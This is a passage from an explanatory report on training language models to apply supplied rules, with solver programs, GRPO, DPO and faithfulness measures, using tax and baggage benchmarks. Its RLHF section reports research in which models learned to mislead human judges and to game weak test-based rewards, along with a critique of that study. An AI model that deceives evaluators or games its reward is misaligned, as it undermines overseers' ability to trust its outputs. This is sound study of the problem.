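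Learning the right format sometimes explains very little of a model's improvement. *How2Everything* (2026) describes training checkpoints from the pretraining of a 7-billion-parameter model to write instructions for practical tasks. SFT added 3 to 5 points at every checkpoint, while the gain from reinforcement learning grew from 3.6 points when pretraining was 10% complete to 20.3 at the end. A weak model should be able to learn a format about as easily as a strong one, so most of the final gain from reinforcement learning probably came from something else.

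### Where each task goes wrong

Dou and colleagues compared failed programs with the reference programs and sorted the errors into four types. Their figures cover hard cases on which GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 failed in every attempt, not errors by the fine-tuned Qwen models.

| Task | Examples in prompt? | Wrong rule | Wrong facts | Numerical | Programming bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax amounts | Yes | 31% | 42% | 22% | 6% |
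| | No | 35% | 52% | 13% | – |
| Tax claims | Yes | 55% | 45% | – | – |
| | No | 47% | 42% | 12% | – |
| Baggage fees | Yes | – | – | 100% | – |
| | No | 12% | 6% | 75% | 7% |
| Housing | Yes | 96.8% | – | – | 3.2% |
| | No | 93.5% | – | – | 6.5% |
| Immigration appeals | Yes | 42.6% | 11.5% | – | 42.3% |
| | No | 77.3% | – | – | 22.7% |

Factual errors can include getting a taxpayer's filing status wrong or misidentifying who counts as a dependant. Numerical errors include mistakes with thresholds and with choosing which bags travel free. Because the Prolog interpreter does the arithmetic, most of these numerical errors are in the formula the model wrote.

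Some of the percentages may be based on very few cases. With examples, o3 got 90.8% of the hard baggage cases right. If a case was included only when all three models got it wrong, the 100% in the table is based on at most seven cases.

These differences may explain why training helped baggage most. Every baggage case uses the same policy, so a convention such as charging only the larger of two fees recurs across the training programs. Housing cases draw on the laws of different states, and a program that encodes one state's law helps little in choosing the right provision in another's. Baggage improved far more than housing even though it had at most 220 training cases and housing had more than 5,000, so the number of examples evidently matters less than whether they repeat what the test requires.

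Tax is somewhere in between, because its statutes stay the same but each case describes a new family with its own marriages, deaths and dependants. A model trained on at most 65 tax-amount cases would see few combinations of these facts.

Zhou and colleagues' results for Qwen-2.5 72B, a larger relative of the fine-tuned model, also suggest that the tasks have different bottlenecks. On the easiest baggage problems, one solved example raised the share of relevant rules the model applied from 58.6% to 90.8%. On the easiest tax problems, it already applied 99.8% of the relevant rules without an example, so an example could only help it apply them correctly. Its rate of correct application rose from 88.8% to 93.1%. Showing a model which rules to use can therefore fix many baggage errors, but a tax calculation has two dozen steps, and any of them may still contain a mistake.

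Even within one task, some rules are harder than others. Models most often overlooked rules that apply only under certain conditions, such as charges for oversized bags, and most often misapplied rules that combine several earlier results. Training on simple cases would give a model little practice with either kind of rule.

### When the output format suits the task

A model may be able to solve a problem in ordinary language but not in the form that training requires. In *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026) trained models to write each solution as a computational graph, in which each node holds a number or an operation on earlier nodes. In the running tax example, the graph for the excess income would have a node for $63,500, a node for $60,000 and a third node that subtracts the second from the first. A program then runs the graph to get the answer.

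The researchers first taught the models the format with SFT, then used GRPO with rewards for a valid graph, a correct result and intermediate values that matched a reference graph. They compared this method with other kinds of training on four small models (2 to 4 billion parameters). The table shows average scores.

| Test | SFT on written reasoning | SFT on graphs | Ordinary GRPO | SFT and GRPO on graphs |
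|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k+ | 24% | 33% | 8% | 35% |
| iGSM | 49% | 47% | 32% | 59% |
| MATH | 40% | 14% | 61% | 19% |
| Entailment | 4% | 9% | 0% | 13% |
| ProofWriter | 48% | 48% | 10% | 61% |

GSM8k+ is the closest of these tests to rule-based computation. It uses grade-school problems, and the prompt gives the four arithmetic symbols new meanings. For example, a plus sign might mean "add the two numbers and subtract 2". Graphs improved results, but most of the gain came from SFT on graphs, and GRPO added only 2 points.

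The comparison with ordinary GRPO exaggerates the benefit of graphs. Only the graph version had SFT before GRPO. Scoring on Entailment and ProofWriter also required every supporting fact and proof step to match the reference, while ordinary GRPO had rewarded only the final answer and its format. A model could therefore score 0% even if it answered the questions correctly.

On MATH, a set of competition problems, ordinary GRPO did far better than graphs. Senatorov and colleagues suggest that the models had seen many of these problems in pretraining and could recall solutions written in ordinary language. They tested for memorisation by checking whether other examples from the same test made a problem's text less predictable to the model, which can happen when the model has memorised that text. This happened with 45.9% of MATH problems for Qwen3-4B, compared with 14.9% for Pythia-1.4B, whose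 training data predates MATH.

Recall probably explains part of the result. After SFT on answers alone, the models got 26% of MATH problems right without any written reasoning, but 0% on GSM8k+, where remembered answers are wrong. However, ordinary GRPO added a further 35 points on MATH. Its written reasoning may have helped by letting the model try an approach and abandon it, whereas a model writing a graph has to commit to each operation as it goes. Three of the four models had learned the graph format but couldn't work out what to put in it. At most 3% of their failed MATH graphs were invalid, while 71% to 76% contained a wrong operation or formula.

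The reward for matching intermediate values made almost no difference on GSM8k+, where Qwen3-4B scored 43.9% with it and 44.0% without it. This result doesn't support using such a reward to fix tax calculations that always end in the wrong figure. However, Qwen3-4B already solved many of the GSM8k+ problems after SFT, so partial credit might still help on a task where complete success is rare.

The best format also depends on the model. Without examples, o3 got 44.4% of *DeonticBench*'s hard tax amounts right by writing programs and 33.5% by answering directly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better by answering directly, with 41.2% right compared with 21.9% for programs.

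### Which tasks need their own training?

Training on one kind of problem helps with some others. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models on 3,000 problems from one of six areas at a time, then tested them on all six. Scores in mathematics, programming and science improved even when the training problems came from another area. Scores on logic puzzles, predicting what a program will do and answering questions about tables improved mainly when the model trained on the same kind of task.

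They suggest that pretraining had already covered the first three areas well, so almost any further training could bring out what the model had learned. This explanation fits the pattern, but they didn't measure how much material from each area was in the pretraining data. Training in other areas also improved results less on harder tests, even within mathematics and programming.

A larger run used about 92,000 training problems from all six areas. The table compares the resulting 7-billion-parameter model with three others that had been trained mostly on mathematics or science.

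| Test | Trained on all six areas | Other three models |
|---|---|---|
| Zebra puzzles (logic) | 39.4 | 0.1–1.0 |
| ARC-AGI (finding a rule from examples) | 3.3 | 0.0–0.8 |
| HiTab (questions about tables) | 74.2 | 50.4–54.4 |
| FinQA (questions about financial reports) | 34.7 | 34.3–37.6 |
| MATH500 | 77.3 | 70.4–87.0 |

The Zebra result looks like a skill that appears only with the right training, though format may matter here too. Because the test gives partial credit, random answers should usually earn more than 1%, so the other models probably failed to give many of their answers in the required form. Better evidence of a new skill is that the trained model still solved more of these puzzles than its base model when both had many attempts, whereas on the AIME mathematics problems the base model caught up at 64 attempts.

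Training on the same or similar tasks doesn't always help enough. The training set included ARC-AGI problems, but the score stayed at 3.3, and a 32-billion-parameter version of the model reached only 7.6. Training on other questions about tables didn't improve results on FinQA, which often requires a calculation from figures in a report.

Mixing tasks seems to do little harm. Cheng and colleagues found that training on an equal mixture of the six areas usually matched or beat training on a single area, although each mixed run also used six times as many problems. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) reports that five areas interfered little with each other, and that those that depend heavily on reasoning helped each other to some extent.

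None of Cheng's six areas involves applying a statute or a company's policy. If applying such rules is like solving logic puzzles, more training on mathematics will improve it little, and developers will need training problems with written rules. The study also doesn't show how training affects the hardest problems, because Cheng and colleagues discarded every problem that a stronger model failed in all 16 attempts.

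## Does it help to train models to write programs for a solver?

A model that writes a program for a solver translates the rules and facts into a formal language, and the solver computes the answer exactly. This removes calculation errors, but a mistranslated rule still gives a wrong answer. Training has made small models much more reliable at using a solver on logic problems, but the best results so far on tax law come from strong models with no special training for the task.

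### How a wrong translation gives an exact answer

The running tax example takes a few lines of Prolog:

```prolog
reduction(Income, R) :-
    Steps is ceiling(max(0, Income - 60000) / 1000),
    R is 50 * Steps.

tax(Income, Tax) :-
    reduction(Income, R),
    Taxable is max(0, Income - max(0, 5000 - R)),
    Tax is 0.10 * min(Taxable, 20000)
         + 0.25 * max(0, Taxable - 20000).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", and words that start with a capital letter are variables. The function `ceiling` rounds up, which implements "or part thereof". For an income of $63,500, Prolog returns the correct tax, $11,675.

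Prolog returns $11,662.50 if the model writes `floor`, which rounds down, and $11,668.75 if the model leaves out the rounding. Both programs run without an error message and do the arithmetic correctly.

Some mistakes show up only in unusual cases. The expression `max(0, 5000 - R)` stops the deduction from falling below zero, which the invented law implies but doesn't state. Without `max`, the program gives the right tax for every income up to $160,000. At $170,000, it calculates a deduction of −$500 and overstates the tax by $125.

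The answer key for RuleArena's tax problems contained a mistake of this kind. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) corrected the program that produced the key so that line 22 of the tax form could not fall below zero. This changed 27 of the 300 answers, enough to move a model's score by up to nine percentage points.

### Tax cases with and without a solver

Jurayj and colleagues tested whether a solver helps models that have had no training in using one. They gave each model the 100 tax-amount cases in SARA in three ways:

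- **Direct answer.** The model reads the statutes and the case and works out the tax itself.
- **Whole program.** It reads the same text but writes a Prolog program containing the relevant rules and facts.
- **Facts only.** The researchers supply a hand-written Prolog version of the statutes, along with Prolog translations of the five most similar cases. The model translates only the facts of the new case.

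A program that crashed or ran for more than ten seconds counted as giving no answer. Each cell below gives the number of correct answers, wrong answers and cases with no answer.

| Model | Direct answer | Whole program | Facts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 13 / 87 / 0 | 2 / 17 / 81 | 42 / 38 / 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9 / 91 / 0 | 1 / 43 / 56 | 70 / 27 / 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, trained on long reasoning | 43 / 57 / 0 | 2 / 1 / 97 | 29 / 57 / 14 |
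| DeepSeek-V3 | 22 / 78 / 0 | 11 / 43 / 46 | 78 / 18 / 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74 / 26 / 0 | 38 / 10 / 52 | 40 / 16 / 44 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48 / 52 / 0 | 39 / 31 / 30 | 87 / 8 / 5 |
| o3 | 56 / 44 / 0 | 75 / 15 / 10 | 81 / 13 / 6 |
| GPT-5 | 76 / 24 / 0 | 53 / 13 / 34 | 86 / 9 / 5 |

Writing a whole program increased the number of correct answers only for o3. The other models gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer correct ones, and for DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 the number of correct answers fell by more than the number of wrong ones.

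Most models did far better when they had to translate only the facts, which suggests that translating the statutes was the main difficulty. The five solved cases probably helped too, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

In the two Llama rows, training on long chains of thought raised the number of correct direct answers from 9 to 43 but lowered the number in the facts-only test from 70 to 29. DeepSeek's models show the same pattern. Jurayj and colleagues suggest that this training teaches a model to carry out reasoning steps itself, when the task is only to map text into symbols.

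They also estimated what a company would have to charge if it filed these returns and paid for its mistakes. If *y* is the true tax and *ŷ* the system's figure, each case costs, in dollars,

$$
\begin{cases}
\hat{y} - y & \text{if the figure is too high} \\
0.2\,(y - \hat{y}) & \text{if it is too low by more than } \max(5000,\ 0.1y) \\
270 & \text{if there is no answer} \\
0 & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
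$$

The $270 is the average cost of filing a return in the United States. An answer of $11,662.50 in the running example would cost nothing, because it is only slightly too low.

Under this formula, no answer often costs less than a wrong one. GPT-5 got 23 fewer cases right when it wrote whole programs, yet its average cost fell from $299 to $123, and o3's fell from $6,432 to $47. A few very large errors dominate some of these averages, so the margins of error are wide. The lowest cost was $15.78, for GPT-5 in the facts-only test, but this excludes the work of translating the statutes by hand.

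Requiring two answers to agree removed many of the remaining errors. GPT-4.1's direct and facts-only answers agreed on the correct tax in 47 cases and never agreed on a wrong one. Two answers from the same method are a weaker check, because o3's direct answers agreed on a wrong figure 17 times.

### Training on successful solver sessions

*Sequent-Prover*, by Ganguly and colleagues, is the strongest evidence that training can improve a model's use of a solver. The model writes a program for Z3, reads the result or error message, and can revise the program over as many as ten turns.

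Z3 reports whether a set of statements can all be true together. To show that a claim follows from some premises, the model first checks that the premises are consistent, then adds the negation of the claim. If Z3 finds that the combined statements can't all be true, the claim follows from the premises.

The researchers took about 1,000 training problems from each of three sets, covering law-school logic games, first-order logic and grid puzzles, and added a small number from other sources. A teacher model, DeepSeek-V4 Flash, usually attempted each problem three times without seeing the answer. The researchers sorted its sessions into three main groups:

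- **Gold** (10,785 sessions). The answer was right, and at least one program ran, contained real content and reflected the problem.
- **Silver** (464). The answer was right but the programs gave it little support.
- **Rejected** (2,995). The answer was wrong, the session didn't finish, or the model didn't use the solver properly.

The student models were first trained on the gold sessions with SFT. DPO then trained them to favour gold sessions over silver or rejected ones for the same problem. The test covered 7,254 problems from 37 benchmarks, with four attempts per problem.

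| Model | Training | Correct per attempt | Right at least once in four | Right all four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | None | 85.6% | 97.0% | 64.1% |
| | SFT | 96.0% | 99.5% | 89.2% |
| | SFT + DPO | 97.0% | 99.8% | 91.7% |
| 9B | None | 94.8% | 99.4% | 85.8% |
| | SFT | 97.2% | 99.7% | 92.3% |
| | SFT + DPO | 97.7% | 99.8% | 93.4% |
| 27B | None | 99.1% | 99.8% | 97.7% |
| | SFT | 98.9% | 99.9% | 97.1% |
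| | SFT + DPO | 99.5% | 100.0% | 98.6% |

Most of the 4B model's gain came from solving problems more consistently. Before training, it solved 2,379 problems on some attempts but not others. Afterwards, it solved about 2,060 of these every time. Of the 215 problems it had failed on all four attempts before training, it solved only about 90 every time afterwards.

The averages include many questions that hardly need a solver, such as trivia and reading comprehension. On the hard reasoning problems, which make up 15% of the test, the 4B model's accuracy per attempt rose from 63.0% to 93.1%. The gain was especially large on ProofWriter, where each problem supplies its own rules and facts. The share of these problems solved on all four attempts rose from 7.4% to 92.6%, though the test had only 54 ProofWriter problems.

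The trained model also used the solver more efficiently. The share of its solver calls that ended in an error fell from 41.3% to 19.0%, and the average number of calls per attempt fell from 4.1 to 2.5.

To find out which parts of the training mattered, Ganguly and colleagues trained several versions of the 4B model and tested them on 1,000 problems from five harder benchmarks.

| Training | Correct per attempt | Right all four times |
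|---|---|---|
| SFT on final answers only | 40.7% | 12.6% |
| SFT on sessions, without the checks on program content | 58.3% | 40.3% |
| SFT on gold sessions | 58.5% | 40.9% |
| The same, then more SFT | 59.1% | 44.0% |
| The same, then DPO | 60.3% | 43.9% |

Training on whole sessions improved the model far more than training on final answers. The checks on program content added almost nothing to accuracy, and DPO did little better than using the same computation for more SFT. These scores are much lower than the model's averages on similar spatial and exam questions in the main test, so comparisons within one test are more informative than the absolute scores.

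The checks on program content are loose. One requires only that at least a quarter of the problem's significant words appear in the program. In the tax example, a program with `floor` and one with `ceiling` would both pass this check. Ganguly and colleagues acknowledge that no automatic check can guarantee that a program means the same as the original text.

In one of their examples of such an error, the premises of a logic problem imply that an animal called Rockie is either a rabbit or a squirrel, and the question is whether Rockie is a turtle. The untrained 4B model added two rules, that no rabbit is a turtle and no squirrel is a turtle. From these, Z3 correctly derived that Rockie is not a turtle, but the expected answer was "uncertain" because the premises don't contain those rules. The trained model translated the stated conditions directly.

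This is the same kind of error as using remembered tax law instead of the statute in the prompt. The added rules are true of real animals, and the solver cannot check where a rule came from.

### Why similar training did less for tax

*DeonticBench* also used SFT and DPO to teach a model to write programs, but when writing Prolog, the model still scored below 5% on hard tax amounts after both stages. The two experiments differ in many ways.

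| | *Sequent-Prover*, 4B model | *DeonticBench*, tax amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training | 85.6% per attempt | About 1% when writing programs |
| Training examples | 10,785 gold sessions | At most 65 tax-amount cases |
| Content of an example | Reasoning, programs, solver messages and corrections | A finished program |
| Attempts to fix a program | Up to ten turns | None |
| Usual form of answer | A choice among a few options | A dollar amount |
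| Rules supplied | Often a short list of premises | About 6,100 tokens of statute |

The difference in starting accuracy probably matters a lot, because the training in *Sequent-Prover* mostly made the model more consistent. A model with a low starting score could still improve, since SFT can also teach methods from a stronger model's examples, but 65 cases may be too few to learn them from.

Feedback from the solver would have helped with some failures. In tests by Jurayj and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B wrote 100 whole programs. Of these, 81 gave no answer, and only 2 of the other 19 were right. If the model had repaired all 81, and they had been right as often as the other 19, it would have solved about 11 cases instead of 2. Error messages can identify a missing bracket or an undefined name, but not a wrong threshold.

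A faulty program is also more likely to lead to the right answer on the logic problems, because they offer only a few options. Dou and colleagues found more wrong answers than missing ones across their benchmark, and many models wrote programs that ran but misstated part of the problem.

### Training with the solver's result as the reward

GRPO suits this task because a solver can run the program from each rollout and a simple check can compare the result with the known answer. Two groups have used GRPO with GSM8K to teach models to write Prolog. GSM8K's word problems require ordinary arithmetic and no written rules, so the results show whether a model can learn to write Prolog, but not whether it can translate a statute.

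Mellgren, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2025), in *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on 1,750 problems. With one attempt per problem, the model solved 85.3% after GRPO and 21.6% after SFT. When they allowed repeated attempts or feedback from Prolog, the best scores were 89.9% and 79.2%.

This comparison is probably unfair to SFT. Both methods used the same settings, so SFT made one pass through the examples at a learning rate about a twentieth of the rate used in *DeonticBench*. Both studies used LoRA, which usually needs a fairly high rate.

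The GRPO model also made little use of the solver. Only 1.1% of its programs contained both a rule of its own and an arithmetic constraint. It usually worked through the problem in prose and left only the final calculation to Prolog, and a correct answer earned the same reward either way.

Mellgren and colleagues tried adding rewards for more structured programs and a penalty for writing the answer directly into the program. The table shows results on 375 problems when the model could retry until a program printed a number.

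| What the prompt asked for | Extra rewards for structure | Correct answers | Programs with structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered steps | No | 89.9% | 1.6% |
| | Yes | 83.7% | 89.6% |
| A review of the reasoning | No | 88.5% | 1.3% |
| | Yes | 87.7% | 91.5% |
| Every number defined by name | No | 66.9% | 94.7% |
| | Yes | 62.4% | 90.4% |

They conclude that developers face a trade-off between accuracy and programs that people can audit, but their results suggest the trade-off can be small. When the prompt asked for a review of the reasoning, the extra rewards raised the share of structured programs from 1.3% to 91.5%. Accuracy fell by less than a point, a drop that could be due to chance.

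The reward in *DeonticBench* had the same flaw, because a program that printed the correct tax received the full reward even if the model had worked out the amount before writing any rules.

*From Reasoning to Code* (Pennino, Raimondi and colleagues, 2025) found that GRPO can also make a model worse at Prolog. With one example in the prompt, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 81.4% of the problems at least once in four attempts. After 1,500 updates of standard GRPO, it solved 67.2%, and its answers had become short and repetitive. A reward that took length into account brought the score to 85.6%, and removing the penalty for moving away from the starting model brought it to 89.3%.

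They attribute the decline mainly to that penalty. But the penalty pulls the model towards its starting point, where it solved 81.4% of the problems, so it can't by itself explain why the model got worse. The model recovered under the new length reward, which suggests that shorter answers caused much of the decline.

Their reward was unusual in penalising wrong answers most, with a program losing 1 point for printing a wrong answer, 0.5 for crashing and 0.1 for timing out. This order agrees with the cost estimates for tax, where no answer is often better than a wrong one. But on problems the model can't yet solve, the reward favours programs that crash over programs that run and print a wrong answer, as the partial credit in *DeonticBench* could also do.

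The gains carried over to harder problems of the same type. Zero-shot accuracy rose from 29.8% to 67.3% on a version of GSM8K with two extra conditions in each problem.

### Tools without further training

Software can also help a model without new training. In *DAR*, Dou and colleagues put the statute in a file and let models search it, read parts of it and run Python programs. They compared this with putting the whole statute in the prompt. The table shows accuracy on DeonticBench's 35 hard tax-amount cases under two agent programs, Terminus-KIRA and Claude Code, which pass the model's commands to a computer and return the results.

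| Model | Statute in the prompt | Terminus-KIRA | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 54% | 69% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 60% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36% | 54% | – |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 53% | 77% | 51% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 37% | 20% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 34% | 11% | 37% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 25% | 14% | 34% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32% | 29% | – |
| Kimi K2 | 8% | 23% | – |

The table only partly supports Dou and colleagues' conclusion that tools help leading proprietary models and harm open ones. The open model Qwen3.5-397B had the highest score of all, and Kimi K2 also improved. The result also depends on the agent program, since Qwen3.5-35B lost 23 points with Terminus-KIRA but gained 3 with Claude Code.

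A ten-minute time limit caused some of the losses, because attempts that ran out of time counted as wrong. With Terminus-KIRA, 24.9% of the open models' attempts across all tasks timed out, compared with 1.7% of the proprietary models' attempts. If Qwen3.5-35B timed out at the open models' rate, it would have solved only about 15% of the tax cases it finished, so timeouts don't explain its whole decline.

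Searching the statute may explain less of the gains for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 than it seems to. Dou and colleagues had switched off both models' extended reasoning. Running a series of commands gave the models a chance to reason step by step and to do the arithmetic in Python, and they had neither option when answering from the prompt.

General ability doesn't fully explain which models benefit either. On the hard baggage cases, GPT-5.2 rose from 2.5% to 36.3% with Terminus-KIRA, but Qwen3.5-397B, the best model on tax, fell from 19% to zero.

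### Tax returns in late 2026

The programs in *DeonticBench* restate the law for every case. Developers can instead translate the law once, check the translation and reuse it, as Nair and colleagues did with the baggage policy. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) did this for 26 US tax forms. Their models wrote a separate function for each calculated line on the forms, producing more than 10,000 lines of code in the programming language Lean.

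The researchers then ran the code on sample returns from OpenTaxSolver, a free tax program, and had the model rewrite functions that gave wrong values. In ordinary debugging, the model revised the program using feedback from running it, while in their own method it rewrote only the functions for the wrong lines. They tested the finished programs on the returns in TaxCalcBench, the benchmark by Bock and colleagues. The table shows the share of 2025 returns with every line exactly right.

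| Model | No program | No program, web search | Program, first version | After ordinary debugging | After line-by-line repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 38.0% | 66.0% | 95.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40.0% | 64.0% | 52.5% | 95.0% | 85.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40.0% | 48.0% | 55.0% | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 6.0% | – | 62.5% | 95.0% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (medium effort) | – | – | 17.5% | 37.5% | 95.0% |
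| Qwen 3.6 8B | – | – | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Han and colleagues emphasise the rise from 66%, the best score without a program, to 100% with their method. GPT-6 had already reached 95% with its first program, so most of the improvement came from writing a program rather than repairing it. For the Claude models and Kimi K3, repair made a much larger difference, and ordinary debugging worked better than the new method. The smallest model couldn't write a usable set of functions under any method.

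The test set has 51 returns, but the percentages for 2025 are consistent with totals of 50 returns for the answers without a program and 40 for the programs. The two groups of scores may therefore cover different returns. For GPT-6, the gap between the two scores is too large for this to explain all of it.

Ordinary debugging sometimes made good programs worse. On 2024 returns, GPT-6's first program got every return right, but its score fell to 86.3% after debugging. The score of Claude Opus 5.5's program fell from 92.2% to 76.5%. The sample returns covered most lines of the forms but only 44% of the alternative paths through the code, so a fix for one sample return could break a case the samples didn't include.

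For a stricter check, the researchers picked 50 lines at random and used Claude Code to compare Claude Opus 5.5's functions with reference versions. Claude Code proved 43 pairs equivalent for every input and found inputs that gave different results for the other seven. Six of these differences came from errors in the model's functions, and one came from an error in the reference, which gave some widowed taxpayers a benefit of $400,000 instead of $200,000. Proofs like these can find mistakes that sample returns miss, but they require a reference program that someone has checked.

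Agents that fill in tax returns without first translating the law still make frequent mistakes. On *TaxLab*, DAPLab found that the best of the nine models, Claude Fable 5.1, reached the correct final outcome on 81.8% of returns. It also had the top score, 77.6%, on Vals AI's broader corporate tax questions, which involve research as well as calculation.

Accurate tax programs don't necessarily show that a model translated the legal text it was given. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) tested functions that models had written for US income tax from 2013 to 2022. The functions matched an independent answer key to within $1 about 95% to 97% of the time, but functions written without any legal text were not clearly worse. One version of the test left out the section that creates the alternative minimum tax, a separate calculation that raises some people's bills.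 The functions still calculated that tax on every return where it was due, apparently because the model recognised the dollar amounts and remembered the rest.

GPT-OSS-120B, which hadn't memorised the amounts, depended more on the documents. Its functions came within 1% of the expected tax on 31% of returns with only the statute, and on 57% with the related documents as well. For models that remember more, a test would need invented or altered rules to show whether the model wrote the program from the text in the prompt.

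## Does RLHF keep reasoning faithful to the rules it is given?

Dou and colleagues conclude that current methods based on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) are "insufficient for robust rule-grounded reasoning", but they trained without human preferences, so they didn't test RLHF.

RLHF proper has a weakness of its own, because people can prefer a wrong answer that looks right. Since 2025, several experiments have trained models to keep to the text they are given. These experiments mostly used automatic checks instead of human preferences, and questions about facts instead of calculations.

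### What a preference reward measures

If a reward model gives answers *a* and *b* the scores *r*(*a*) and *r*(*b*), the predicted probability that a person prefers *a* is

$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big)$$

where σ is the same function as in the DPO loss.

Suppose judges compare two equally well-written solutions to the running tax example, one ending in $11,675 and the other in $11,662.50. One judge in ten redoes the calculation and picks the right solution, and the others choose at random. The right solution wins 55% of the time, so its score advantage is log(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. Suppose also that 75% of judges prefer the clearer of two equally correct solutions. The clearer solution then has a score advantage of log(0.75/0.25), or 1.10.

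If these advantages add up, a clear solution with the wrong tax outscores a less clear one with the right tax by 0.90. The reward model then predicts that people will prefer the wrong solution 71% of the time. Collecting more judgements of the same kind wouldn't change this. Half the judges would have to redo the calculation before correctness counted as much as clarity.

### Were human judges misled?

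Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder to spot. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and a DeepSeek model of the same size to write programs. They then paid people to judge the results, giving them three minutes for each answer, ten minutes for each program and a bonus for correct judgements.

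| Task | Source of the reward | Change in approval by judges | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Model of human judgements on this task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | Model of general human preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the share of correct answers hardly changed. The last two columns can be compared directly because they cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

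Wen and colleagues based the programming reward on tests rather than on a model of human preferences. They had noticed that people usually try a program on a few simple inputs, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. One program written after this training passed all four tests that a judge devised, but only 26.8% of the full set. An automatic check can therefore have the same weakness as a human judge if it overlooks the same errors. When the researchers rewarded full correctness instead, the models got more answers right and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

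Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later disputed these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on ICLR Blogposts. They describe two problems in the code for the question-answering task. The reward model wasn't given the passage, so it could score an argument only on how convincing it sounded. The model being trained was given only the start of each passage, which in about 86% to 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question.

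Chandna and colleagues reran the version of the experiment with general human preferences, but gave both models the whole passage, switched to Llama 3.1 and had the model write a chain of thought. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they kept Llama 3.1 but cut the passages again, accuracy remained close to chance.

RLHF can therefore improve accuracy when the reward model is given the text needed to judge an answer. But the critics reran only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether the remaining wrong answers would still mislead people. A tax calculation is also harder to judge than an answer about a passage, because even a reward model given the statute would have to count the reductions to tell $11,675 from $11,662.50.

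### Right answers and right reasoning

Checking the final tax figure prevents persuasive wrong answers from being rewarded, but a model that misreads a rule and happens to reach the right figure still gets the full reward.

Researchers use "faithful" for two properties of reasoning. The first is groundedness, which means that each step is based on the rules and facts supplied. The second is that the steps in a chain of thought are what led the model to its answer. A model that remembers a tax figure and then writes a plausible derivation lacks the second property, even if every step is correct. A model that misreads "or part thereof" in a rule and calculates accordingly has the second property, but its reasoning isn't grounded.

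Mohammadi, Kozák and Giachanou compared GRPO and DPO on GSM8K in *Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (December 2025). They trained four sizes of Qwen2.5, using about 1,200 pairs of solutions for DPO and a similar number of questions for GRPO. The GRPO reward covered the format, the final answer and the numbers in the reasoning. They tested each model on 200 problems.

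| Model size (parameters) | Accuracy after DPO | Accuracy after GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 31.5% | 25.0% |
| 3 billion | 16.5% | 5.5% |
| 7 billion | 43.5% | 72.0% |
| 14 billion | 74.0% | 75.5% |

Mohammadi and colleagues suggest that unsuitable training settings caused the low scores at 3 billion parameters. This is probably right, since Mellgren and colleagues got far better results from a Qwen2.5 model of that size that used Prolog. At 14 billion parameters, the methods differ by only three problems.

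The study measured faithfulness in two ways. A natural language inference model estimated whether the written reasoning entailed the reference explanation, and a larger language model, Gemma 3 27B, rated the reasoning for coherence and correctness. At 14 billion parameters, GRPO scored 0.491 on entailment and DPO scored 0.314. Their ratings were 0.748 and 0.576, respectively. At 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO scored 0.476 on entailment and DPO scored 0.313, but their ratings were similarly low, at 0.120 and 0.134, respectively.

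Mohammadi and colleagues take these scores as a sign that GRPO's written reasoning better reflects how the model decides. Neither measure can show that, because both compare or rate the text without testing whether it affected the answer. The entailment score also doesn't track accuracy, since the smallest GRPO model solved only a quarter of the problems but scored well above the largest DPO model, which solved 74%. The score may partly reflect how the GRPO models laid out their solutions. Without scores for the untrained models, the comparison also can't show whether either method made reasoning more faithful.

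A more direct test is to change the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes. In the tax example, a researcher could replace "four reductions" with "three" in the model's reasoning. If the final tax stays at $11,675, the model didn't get it from the written count. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) examined training on measures of this kind, some of which alter the written reasoning and others the model's parameters. Training on the first kind improved scores on the second in 40 of 48 combinations of model, measure, method and dataset, but the size of the gain varied a lot. The measures evidently overlap, though a good score on one doesn't guarantee a good score on another.

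### Training models to keep to the supplied text

A model's prompt may contradict what the model learned in pretraining. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, used GRPO to train models to follow the prompt in such cases. They had GPT-4o use facts from Wikidata to write 10,000 questions with accompanying passages. Some passages stated the answer plainly, some required combining several facts, some mixed in irrelevant material, and some replaced the true answer with a false one. For the last kind, a model earned the reward only by giving the false answer in the passage.

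The table shows accuracy for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The passages in ConFiQA and FaithEval contradict what models learned in training, while FollowRAG uses search results that may be irrelevant or lack the answer.

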